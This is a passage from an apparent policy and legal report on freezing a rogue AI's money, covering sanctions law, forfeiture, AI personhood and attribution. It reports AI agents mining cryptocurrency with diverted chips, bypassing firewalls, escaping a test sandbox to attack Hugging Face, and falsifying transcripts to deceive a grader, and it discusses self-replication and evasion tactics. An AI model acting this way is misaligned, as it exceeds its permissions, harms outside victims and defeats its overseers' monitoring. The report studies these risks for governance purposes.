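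The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it had connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required for the agent's tasks.

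The researchers then tightened the restrictions on the agent and changed its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. They built training examples in which the agent could take an unsafe shortcut and paired them with safe solutions.

ROME is evidence that an agent can start looking for resources without being told to, but not that any AI has a fortune. *Let It Flow* does not give the amount mined or explain who could have spent it. The team regards the mining as a side effect of trial-and-error training, and the agent may not have had any lasting aim to make money. This account comes from the team itself, and neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios's questions.

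A financial regulator would have struggled to catch the episode. Mining can pay new coins straight into a wallet, so there may be no bank, exchange or victim to report a missing payment. The company that owned the servers noticed the traffic and could stop it.

But the owner of the servers may lose control or may not know what is running on them. Allen and colleagues warn of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which nobody could shut down. Someone might build such an agent to persist, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. They leave open the question of how anyone would stop an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene.

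Allen and colleagues also cite experiments suggesting that models could do part of what self-replication requires. In one, existing models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, models managed many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers but could not finish the process, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. Newer models may well do better, because the length of task an agent can complete alone has, they report, doubled about every seven months since 2019.

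### Could a rogue AI spend its money on computing power?

Money is of little use to an AI if nobody will sell it anything. Russia had a small version of this problem with its IMF special drawing rights, which it kept but could hardly use. If cloud companies and chip sellers all refused to sell to a rogue AI, they could make its cryptocurrency almost as useless without anyone freezing it.

Researchers disagree about whether sellers could do this. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published a threat model describing how rogue agents that copy themselves could cause harm. METR saw no decisive barrier to such agents earning money and buying computing power.

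Another discussion began that May under a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that people were paying too little attention to AI systems that copy themselves and adapt in the wild, and called for a nonproliferation treaty.

One side in the debate thought it would be hard to stop rogue agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from buying computing power. It argued that agents that did more work would be easier to notice and shut down, and that rogue agents would struggle to keep up with the leading AI companies because they would have much less computing power. It also argued that if governments could agree to slow AI development as a whole, they could surely agree to restrict rogue agents.

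The other side doubted that sellers could keep them out. Powerful chips were already spread around the world, often with little record of who had them, and one participant reported renting several large servers without any identity check. Some countries might keep their rules loose to attract business. Law enforcement has also found it very difficult to eliminate hacker networks, even with a lot of resources.

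The two sides disagreed less than it first appears. The doubters accepted that governments could probably shut rogue agents out of most of the world's chip supply, especially as newer chips came under tighter control, and they did not think the agents would match a well-funded company. They argued that some agents would survive, while the optimists argued mostly that the agents could be kept small, so both could be right.

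Stricter identity checks on buyers of computing power would help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes applying banks' Know Your Customer rules to large cloud providers. Customers above a certain level of computing power would have to prove who they were and explain what they planned to do. Providers would log their use under that identity, report suspicious activity and turn away unverified customers above the limit. Regulators would inspect the records.

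Such logs would also help with a freeze, because they would connect a payment to a customer and a customer to a machine. But the proposal is mainly about access to the large systems developers use to train AI. Running copies of an existing model takes far less computing power than training one, so a limit set for training might miss a rogue AI.

Regulators could measure how well the checks work by sending testers to buy computing power without proper identification and counting how many sellers refused. A high refusal rate among the big cloud companies would support the optimists only if smaller sellers, and sellers in other countries, refused nearly as often. The tests would have to include capable AI systems posing as customers, since a check that stops a careless person might not stop such a system.

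The outcome also depends on whether a rogue AI can earn more than its computing power costs. Suppose each copy earns $1,500 a month and costs $1,000 to run. The AI can then use the profit from each copy to pay for more copies. Now suppose the big sellers refuse to deal with it, and the remaining ones charge twice as much. Each copy then loses $500 a month, so the AI can no longer pay for its own growth, even though all the computing power it wants is still for sale.

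A freeze would matter more in that situation. If the AI had 100 such copies and $1 million in savings, it could cover its losses for 20 months. A freeze that caught half of the savings would cut that to 10 months. If every copy were still making a profit, the same freeze would set the AI back but not stop it from growing.

These sums are invented, and they leave out the AI's option of not paying. ROME used its developers' chips without permission, so it didn't have to persuade a seller, pass an identity check or pay a bill.

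## Whether the law can freeze property held by something that is not a person

Even if a bank or stablecoin issuer could block a rogue AI's money within minutes, it would need a legal reason to do so. Governments normally freeze the property of people, companies and states, and the law does not treat an AI system as any of these. American and British courts can also freeze property without knowing who owns it, but usually only if there is evidence of a crime or some other legal wrong. So they could freeze money an AI had stolen more easily than money it had earned.

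### Who can be a sanctions target

OFAC's regulations define a "person" as an individual or an entity, and an "entity" as a partnership, trust, corporation, group or other organisation. EU asset freezes apply to "natural or legal persons, entities or bodies". A program running on a rented server fits neither description well.

OFAC publishes cryptocurrency addresses as belonging to a person or organization. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes how OFAC added two addresses to its entry for Iran's central bank after Tether and American law enforcement had frozen about $344 million in stablecoins at those addresses. To list a rogue AI's addresses in the same way, OFAC would have to decide whose they were.

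Lawmakers have shown little interest in making AI systems legal persons. The EU has withdrawn a proposal for "electronic personhood", according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). In the United States, a House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to suspend or shut down its system after a loss of control. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and it gives the Secretary no power over money. If a copy of the AI had escaped to servers the company did not run, the company could do little to carry out the order.

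### The foreign element in American sanctions

Most American freezes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Before using it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. That threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then block only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

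A president can easily declare the emergency. Presidents declared 69 under the act between 1977 and January 2024, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service report. Those emergencies have lasted nearly nine years on average, and none has ended without a president's agreement.

The foreign requirements are much harder to get around because Congress meant them as limits. A 1977 Senate report said that IEEPA would not let presidents "regulate purely domestic economic transactions". Suppose an American company's AI escapes, rents servers in Ohio and keeps its money in a Texas bank under an American nominee's name. The threat is domestic and no foreigner has an interest in the account, so the president could not use IEEPA to freeze it, however dangerous the AI was.

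The same AI might fall under the act if it moved abroad. No court has decided such a case, so the answers below are inferences from the act's wording.

| Where the AI runs and where its money is | Foreign threat? | Foreign interest in the money? | Could the president block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US servers, American nominee's account | No | No | No |
| Foreign servers, American nominee's account | Probably | No, unless the nominee acts for a foreigner | Probably not |
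| Foreign servers, foreign shell company's account in New York | Probably | Yes, the company's | Probably |
| Foreign servers, self-custody coins that the AI earned | Probably | Unclear, because an AI has no nationality | Doubtful |
| Foreign servers, coins stolen from a foreign exchange | Probably | Yes, the exchange's | Probably, if the coins are within US jurisdiction |

An AI that hid behind a foreign shell company would be easier to sanction than one that used an American nominee. If the property belonged to a victim, the president would block it to protect it, as George H. W. Bush did with Kuwait's assets in 1990.

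The most relevant existing national emergency is the one Barack Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* quotes it as covering activities "originating from, or directed by persons located" substantially outside the United States. The word "originating" could help the emergency cover a rogue AI, because an attack can originate on a foreign server without any person directing it.

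But in June 2025 Donald Trump explicitly limited these sanctions to foreign persons. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the aim was to prevent their use against domestic political opponents. The change may have made little practical difference. In *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), the Congressional Research Service could not find any earlier cyber sanctions against a domestic person. A later president could undo Trump's change with another order, but only Congress could remove IEEPA's own foreign requirements.

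IEEPA also exempts "information" and "informational materials". The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether this exemption covers exporting a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). This uncertainty could complicate an order against an AI's software, but a bank balance is plainly not informational material.

### Tornado Cash

The closest American case on freezing something that nobody controls is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2024. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace.

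A user can put 100 units of the cryptocurrency ether into a shared pool, receive a secret password, and later use it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If thousands of people use the pool, outsiders struggle to match withdrawals with deposits. The pools are smart contracts. In a 2020 ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, the developers permanently gave up their power to change them. Since then nobody has been able to alter or remove the pools, or stop anyone from using them.

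North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash's pools to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its main sanctions list and included at least 20 of its unchangeable contracts. Six users sued, including one who had used the service to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

The users won in November 2024. IEEPA lets the president block property, and the court held that property means something a person can own. An owner has at least some control over a thing and can usually exclude other people from it. Nobody could control the pools or exclude anyone from them. Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money after OFAC imposed the sanctions.

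The Treasury argued that the pools were "contracts" or "services", both of which its definition of property includes. The appeals judges replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and here one side was only software. They also found that the code was a tool for providing a service, not a service itself. They disagreed with the trial court's comparison of the pools to a vending machine, because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it and nobody could shut down the pools.

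The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" or whether it had an "interest" in the pools. Its decision binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the ruling may apply narrowly, because many groups that run blockchain services keep some control over their software, and that control could make the software property.

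### The AI's software and the AI's money

*Van Loon* would probably not stop a government from treating most AI software as property. Developers normally own their models' weights, and whoever runs a server can delete the copy on it. So an AI on an ordinary server is more like the vending machine than the pools, even if nobody has found the server. But if the developer is an American company, it may be the software's only owner, in which case IEEPA would not cover the software.

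The Fifth Circuit's ruling would matter more for an AI that someone had built into unchangeable smart contracts on a network with no operator. Under the court's reasoning, nobody would own those contracts, so OFAC could not block them as property.

Coins and bank balances are things people can own, and money is the first item in OFAC's list of examples of property. An AI therefore could not protect its coins by pointing out that nobody controls its software. To freeze them, the government would still have to show that a foreign country or national had an interest in them.

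If an AI stole its coins, the victim usually has the best claim to them. It is harder to decide who has the best claim to coins the AI earned. It might be the developer, the person who set the AI running, or possibly nobody. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that courts could use familiar legal standards to decide who is liable for the acts of an AI with no owner, which it calls "Orphan AI". It calls the ownership of what such an AI produces "the more complicated question".

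An AI could make the question even harder by locking money in an unchangeable contract that pays anyone who completes a task. The Fifth Circuit remarked that nobody could control the ether in the Tornado Cash pools, but depositors in those pools had passwords that let them withdraw their own money. If nobody could withdraw from the AI's contract before finishing the task, it would be hard to say who owned the money. Once the contract paid someone, the money would belong to that person, and a government could try to freeze it in the usual way.

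### Suing the property

An American court can freeze property without a sanctions target through civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government has used forfeiture to pursue al-Qaeda's assets in the United States. The defendant in one such case was the money, so the case is called *United States v. All Funds on Deposit with R.J. O'Brien & Associates*.

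The government has to connect the property to a crime that allows forfeiture, for instance as the proceeds of a theft. Agents generally need a warrant to seize it. A judge can issue one within a day if the agents show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the law allows forfeiture. The government must prove its case on the balance of probabilities to keep the property. If someone files a claim to seized property, the government usually has 90 days to go to court, and a contested case can last for years.

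*United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin* shows that the government can take control of property long before the courts settle who owns it. In November 2020 it took custody of bitcoin worth about $1 billion, which a hacker identified in court papers only as "Individual X" had stolen from Silk Road, an online drug market. Other people claimed the coins, and an appeals court did not reject their claims until August 2023, but no one outside the government could move the money in the meantime.

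In that case, Individual X agreed to give up the bitcoin, but a rogue AI with the only copy of the secret key might refuse. The government would then own the coins after a forfeiture judgment but be unable to move them.

### Orders against persons unknown

In England a victim can ask a court to freeze a thief's assets without knowing the thief's name. The victim must show a good arguable case, grounds for believing that the defendant has assets, and a real risk that the defendant will hide or spend them. The judge also decides whether an order would be fair. Judges can hear urgent applications the same day without telling the defendant. In return, the victim must disclose the weaknesses in their own case and usually has to promise compensation if the order turns out to be wrong.

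*Fetch.ai v Persons Unknown* (2021) arose after thieves got into a technology company's account at the exchange Binance in June and sold its cryptocurrency far too cheaply, at a loss of more than $2.6 million. By 15 July, the High Court had granted a worldwide freezing order and told Binance to disclose information about the accounts involved. To avoid punishing buyers who might have acted innocently, the judge distinguished them from the people behind the fraud.

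A "person unknown" must still be a person, so if an AI acted entirely alone, a victim might obtain an order that applies to nobody. The UK Supreme Court also held in *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019) that a claimant generally cannot sue someone it can neither identify nor notify of the case.

Neither problem would necessarily stop a court from freezing the AI's money. The victim could claim the stolen coins as their own property and sue an exchange that held them. The description "persons unknown" could also cover any human who held an account for the AI. If an exchange in England learned of a freezing order and knowingly helped someone break it, a court could punish the exchange for contempt.

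### British account and wallet freezing orders

Since 2018, British police and some other agencies have been able to ask a magistrates' court for an account freezing order. They need only reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct or that someone intends to use it for such conduct, and they do not have to prove who controls the account. They can apply without warning the account holder, the court can decide at a single short hearing, and the freeze can last up to two years. To take the money permanently, the agency must prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

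The National Crime Agency used this power in 2018 against accounts belonging to Vlad Luca Filat, a student in London. It argued that the money came from the crimes of his father, a former prime minister of Moldova. In February 2019 the court ordered the forfeiture of about £466,000. The agency did not need to convict the son of anything, and a nominee for an AI could be in a similar position.

Since April 2024, courts have also been able to freeze cryptocurrency wallets under the same suspicion test. The order goes to a UK-connected firm that runs the wallet, so it cannot stop payments from a self-custody wallet. Officers have separate powers to seize cryptocurrency, but they would first need a way to move it.

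### When no human has committed a crime

The American and British forfeiture powers both depend on unlawful conduct, and it is unclear whether an AI can commit any. *Law-Following AI*, an article that proposes giving AI agents legal duties, observes that legal commands are ultimately directed at human beings. Animals can act but cannot break the law. If courts took the same view of AI systems, an AI that drained an exchange without human help might not have committed theft, and the coins it took might not be the proceeds of a crime.

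Prosecutors would probably look for an offence by a human instead. A nominee who lied to open a bank account may have committed fraud, and a person who launders money for an AI may have committed several crimes. But an AI that opened a wallet by itself would not need a nominee. A civil claim by the victim is more promising here, because their ownership of the coins does not depend on whether the thief had a guilty mind.

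Money that an AI earned honestly would be the hardest to freeze. If an AI made $1 million by writing software for satisfied customers, there would be no victim and perhaps no crime. In Britain the police could argue that someone intended to use the money unlawfully, but if the only plans were the AI's, it would again be unclear whether they could count as plans for unlawful conduct.

*Law-Following AI* proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties under the law but need not have any rights. This could help close the gap, because if criminal law applied to AI agents directly, prosecutors could more easily argue that stolen coins were the proceeds of a crime. But the proposal's main purpose is to require developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, and a rogue AI would be an agent for which that safeguard had failed.

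### Naming the people who work for the AI

A government that could not sanction an AI might still be able to sanction its helpers. Under the 2015 cyber order, the Treasury can list anyone who has "materially assisted" the malicious activities it covers. Because assisting the activities is enough, the Treasury might list a foreign nominee without first deciding whether an AI is a person. The freeze would also cover any company in which the nominee owned at least half.

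Sanctioning the nominees who hold property for an AI would extend a familiar practice. Friedman's *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare* describes how the Treasury sanctions foreign hackers and their facilitators while the Justice Department brings criminal charges. But the cyber sanctions order no longer covers American helpers, so officials would have to use forfeiture or prosecution against them. An AI could also hire new nominees faster than officials could sanction existing ones.

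Some nominees would be innocent. A freelancer might open an account for a seemingly ordinary foreign client, or an AI might open one with a stolen identity. If OFAC listed the freelancer, banks would block their wages and savings along with the AI's money. A forfeiture case or a British freezing order against the one suspicious account would do much less harm, so governments should probably prefer them when they are unsure what a nominee knew.

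Correcting a mistaken freeze is slow. Someone on OFAC's list can ask for removal, apply for a licence to use some of the money, or sue. In a lawsuit, the judge normally asks whether OFAC's decision was arbitrary and whether substantial evidence supported it. The government may show the judge classified evidence that the other side never sees. The users of Tornado Cash won their appeal more than two years after the first listing, and only on a question of law. Americans who lose property to civil forfeiture have a better defence, because they can recover it by proving that they did not know about the crime.

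Putting an AI's cryptocurrency addresses on a sanctions list could hurt people who had never dealt with it. Anyone can send coins to a public address without the recipient's consent. The Fifth Circuit noted that some people might become liable simply because someone had sent them money through Tornado Cash. A rogue AI could exploit this by sending small amounts to thousands of strangers, and exchanges would then have to clear many innocent customers.

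### Liability for an AI's payments

AI agents raise a related problem when they pay someone who is already under sanctions. Suppose an American company gives an agent a stablecoin wallet and tells it to pay suppliers, and one of the suppliers is a front for a sanctioned Iranian bank. OFAC can fine the company even if no employee knew about the payment, because civil liability is strict, as it is for banks. In a criminal case, prosecutors would need to show that the company broke the law knowingly or wilfully, and deliberately avoiding sanctions checks could be enough.

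Enzer and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, expect officials to ask who controlled the payment, who could have known about it and who benefited. Officials would look first to the company that deployed the agent if it funded the wallet or set the spending limits. A wallet provider could be liable if it held the keys or approved transactions, and a stablecoin issuer if it had the power to freeze the coins. People who wrote code that nobody can now change or control would face less risk. In *Van Loon*, the court similarly distinguished software that someone controls from software that no one controls.

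These tests would be hard to apply to a rogue AI. If it had opened its own wallet and filled it with its own earnings, the deployer would not have funded, approved or benefited from the payments. The deployer did release the agent, and perhaps could have foreseen the danger, but Enzer and colleagues do not discuss agents that have escaped their deployers' control. OFAC might find it easier to pursue the companies that processed the payments.

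Strict liability could still make sanctions against a rogue AI more effective. If OFAC managed to list a company that the AI used, any American business that sold the company computing power could face a fine, even if it had not recognised the customer. Cloud providers would have a strong reason to check who their customers were.

### Should AI systems have legal status?

Many of these difficulties would disappear if the AI were a legal person or had a registered owner. Officials could then put the name of the AI or its owner on a list, and banks could search for that name as they searched for Russia's central bank.

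*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues for giving some AI systems a limited form of legal personhood. It describes a hypothetical AI that pays for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the AI then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. The paper compares this with maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship whose owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner does not appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Under a similar rule, a court could seize an AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

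*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more formal arrangement called an "A-corp", a legal entity that could contain many changing AI systems and that the law would treat as one actor. Its founders would have to disclose who owned it, and a change of owner would take effect only after they recorded it publicly. OFAC could list an A-corp like any other company. In the formula for the share frozen, matching would be close to 1 for any money held in its name.

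The objection to giving an AI legal status is that it could strengthen the AI's claim to the money. An AI that lawfully owned its frozen assets could demand them back, as Russia's central bank has gone to court over its money at Euroclear. It could hire lawyers, challenge the government's evidence and perhaps argue that a long freeze violated its rights. It could also own property openly while it was still behaving well, and so be much richer by the time anyone wanted to stop it.

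Leibo and colleagues reply that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can separate, so an AI could be sued and sanctioned without, for example, being allowed to vote. This is a reasonable legal design, but the separation might not last. American courts gave corporations constitutional protection for their property in the nineteenth century and extended their free speech rights in the twentieth. If lawmakers made AIs legal persons mainly to make them easier to punish, later judges might still give them more rights.

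An AI may not need a new law to acquire some of these rights. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* concludes that an ownerless AI could not form a corporation under existing rules, because a corporation needs legal persons to oversee it, but that it might in theory be able to create a limited liability company or partnership with no human members. Such a company could own the AI's money. Because the company would be an entity, it would be much easier to sanction than the AI itself.

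A public registry could record a responsible human or company without making the AI a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which every obligation belongs to a legal person and an AI with unclear ownership cannot register. A registered AI that loses contact with its owner loses its authority when its digital credential expires or it misses a check-in. Every service in the system then refuses to deal with it. Those services would stop accepting the AI's money without officials first having to prove who owned it.

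For freezing money, the registry looks better than personhood. It would give investigators a name to start from without giving the AI a legal claim to anything. But it would work only if banks, exchanges and cloud companies turned unregistered agents away. Otherwise a rogue AI could avoid registering, or find a nominee to log in and pose as an ordinary human customer.

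## How investigators could show that an AI controls an asset

Before officials could freeze a rogue AI's money, investigators would have to connect the money to the AI. In July 2026 it took nine days to trace a break-in at one company to another company's AI models, even though the second company ran the models and kept detailed logs. Connecting money to an AI running on servers nobody has found could take much longer or fail.

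Investigators would have to show three things:

- A particular account or secret key controls the asset.
- Software operates that account or key, not a person.
- The software is the rogue system, and nobody is using it as a tool.

Small doubts about each of the three points add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If investigators are 90 percent sure of each point, assuming the ones before it are right, they can be only 73 percent sure that the AI controls the asset. If they are 75 percent sure of each, the figure falls to 42 percent, which is too low for a court that decides on the balance of probabilities.

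Proof of the theft may be enough to freeze stolen money. But officials would need to show all three to freeze everything the AI had, including money it had earned.

### Which account or key controls the asset

A bank knows exactly which account holds a sum of money but is less sure who controls the account, because it relies on identity documents, phone numbers and login records, all of which a customer can forge or disguise.

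To trace cryptocurrency, investigators start from an address that received the coins and look for other addresses with the same owner. For example, if a single payment spends coins from several addresses, whoever sent it probably had the keys to all of them. Investigators then follow the payments until some reach an exchange that has a customer's name on file.

This can work even against a state's suppliers. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives an example from September 2025, when the US Justice Department asked a court to order the forfeiture of a cryptocurrency wallet that it linked to an Iranian company making navigation modules for military drones.

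Tracing fails if the owner breaks the trail, for instance with a mixing service such as Tornado Cash. It can also wrongly link strangers, because an exchange may pay many customers' withdrawals from the same pool of coins. Arnold warns that AI systems can analyse blockchain patterns in real time and change how they mix coins to avoid detection.

It is hard to measure how often such tracing is wrong. Investigators usually learn the true owner only if someone confesses or if they get records from an exchange or a seized computer. Those cases are probably easier to trace than average, so a high success rate among them would be weak evidence about the rest.

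### Companies that paid North Korea without knowing it

North Korea's remote IT workers show how badly ordinary identity checks can fail. In 2017 the UN Security Council banned North Korean labourers from working abroad, and the pandemic then cut off much of the income the country still earned from them. According to Arnold, North Korea responded by assigning thousands of IT workers to take remote jobs with companies around the world. Most of these workers were in China, Russia and Southeast Asia. The US government estimated in 2022 that one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year.

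The workers hid their locations, used forged documents and recruited helpers, some of whom did not know whom they were helping. In 2025 an American court sent one helper to prison for giving the workers an online presence in the United States. She had helped them get jobs at 309 American companies.

All 309 companies knew which account they were paying but not who was really doing the work. The clients of a rogue AI that earned money as a freelance programmer could be in the same position.

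The figure of 309 companies shows that a single network can get past hundreds of employers. Investigators can't calculate an error rate for identity checks from that figure alone, because they would also need to know how many North Korean applicants employers had turned away and how many were still working undetected.

As governments warned companies about the scheme, the workers began using AI to write CVs and cover letters, invent online personas, and change their faces during live video interviews. Arnold expects AI to make this kind of deception much more common, because it can mass-produce convincing documents and "synthetic identities", which combine stolen personal details with invented ones. Banks and investigators do many of their forgery checks by hand, so a large increase in forgeries could overwhelm them.

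Mistakes in paperwork often expose networks of shell companies, because someone has to complete and file documents for every company. AI could also remove this weakness, since it could keep the records consistent while managing far more companies than a person could.

Arnold bases the study mainly on interviews, official reports and earlier research, so it is better evidence of the methods in use than of how often they succeed. It also combines present cases with forecasts, including one that networks of AI agents will increasingly make it useless to target the people in an evasion scheme. That may happen, but the North Koreans still needed an American helper whom the police could arrest.

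### Whether software operates the account

Investigators may recognize a program by its behavior. It can make payments at any hour, react within seconds and repeat a task thousands of times. Server logs may include commands it ran, and it may spend money on computing power or access to AI models.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had plenty of this evidence after the break-in of July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The attacker carried out thousands of small actions from many temporary computing environments, and its system for controlling the hacked machines moved automatically between public web services. Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack.

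A bank would usually have little evidence that an AI controls an account, perhaps only a login and a few transfers. Ordinary software also makes payments automatically, so a payroll program that pays 3,000 people at midnight could look more automated than a careful AI. An AI could avoid attention by acting slowly or by hiring someone to log in and make the payments.

Investigators can also mistake a person for an AI, for instance when a cryptocurrency platform falsely advertises an AI trader.

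### Whether the software is somebody's tool

A transfer looks the same to a bank whether an AI made it for its own purposes or on a thief's instructions. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know who started the AI, what instructions it received, who pays for its servers and whether anyone can stop it.

The best source of evidence is often the company that provides the model, which may keep logs of the model's instructions and actions. But many models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer has no logs of their use. Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence which kind of model had attacked it. It thought the model might be either open-weight or a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed.

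Investigators would also have to show that nobody was directing the AI, which is hard because an operator may be well hidden. People also have reasons to mislead investigators. A thief could claim that a rogue AI had taken the money, and a developer whose AI had escaped might blame a hacker.

An AI's own explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. It initially said the models had believed the targets were part of a simulation, basing this claim on repeated statements in their written reasoning. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. One model had kept attacking when researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real, and had stopped only when the evidence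 was unambiguous.

There have been too few confirmed cases to estimate how often investigators would get this wrong. The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented example.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet connection. The agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for information that could help them pass the test.

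Most of the dates below come from the two companies. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives the time of the first recovered action, and the blogger Dubach gives the date when Hugging Face cut off the agents.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the internet |
| 9 | At 02:28 UTC, the agents take the first of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovers |
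| 11 | The agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent attacked it, and says it has told the police |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate suspicious activity in its own systems |
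| 20 | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face found and stopped the attack within about two days of the agents entering its main systems, but identifying the model took another week.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the companies made the match by comparing records. OpenAI's staff had found an outside storage account that the agents were using, whose files included login credentials for Hugging Face. They contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

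*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. According to Willison, OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until Hugging Face told it that the credentials no longer worked. The evidence was strong because the two companies had collected it separately.

OpenAI made the connection when it did partly by luck. The agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems, and this, rather than anything involving Hugging Face, set off the alert on 19 July. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

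OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents taking the same security test and decided the test could continue. The agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, fixed the flaws it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet a day later.

OpenAI's logs were not enough by themselves. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, it already had records that could have identified the attacker, but it still thought it might be a victim. Someone had to suspect a connection before anyone would compare the two sets of records.

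### The innocent account holders

The agents used other people's accounts to carry out the attack. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used login details exposed on the internet to enter four accounts at four services. They relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another.

They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. Modal said the application was designed to run code from anyone on the internet, and that Modal's platform was never compromised. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later changed its report to make this clear.

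An investigator who relied only on the names on these accounts would have blamed the wrong people. If the accounts had held money, a freeze based on those names would have hurt the victims without affecting the AI.

### When the developer cooperates

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew its models were responsible. It stopped the security tests on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of experimental models by 23 July, but it found one more copy running on 29 July. It also let outside researchers examine the agents' logs.

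This was probably close to the easiest case for investigators. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI had logs of their actions and could switch them off. They were also trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, not to build up a fortune. If a rogue AI copied itself to rented or stolen servers, its developer would have no logs of what it did there. The developer might still recognise the model's style or methods, but that would be weaker evidence than a matching credential.

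Even a cooperative developer can have unreliable logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

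Some agents had worked out how to falsify the transcripts of their actions. They wrongly believed that an automatic grader would check the transcripts for cheating. With one method, an agent could appear to run one command while running another. The researchers found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though every case they saw was small.

An AI trying to hide money would have a stronger reason to do this, so investigators should check its transcripts against records it could not have altered, such as those of a bank or a victim. METR's investigation also had gaps. Its data lacked some of the agents' messages, and there was so much to read that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable.

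Anthropic's investigation began without a complaint from a victim. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

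The search had also missed a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in from January. It had held the logs for about seven months. If an AI stole money in the same way from a victim who did not notice, investigators might never start looking.

### Choosing a response before knowing who the attacker is

Governments may have to act before investigators have an answer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants handled this problem in Robot Insurgency, a RAND crisis exercise. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

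The participants played senior officials advising the president. In the first part of the two-hour exercise, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

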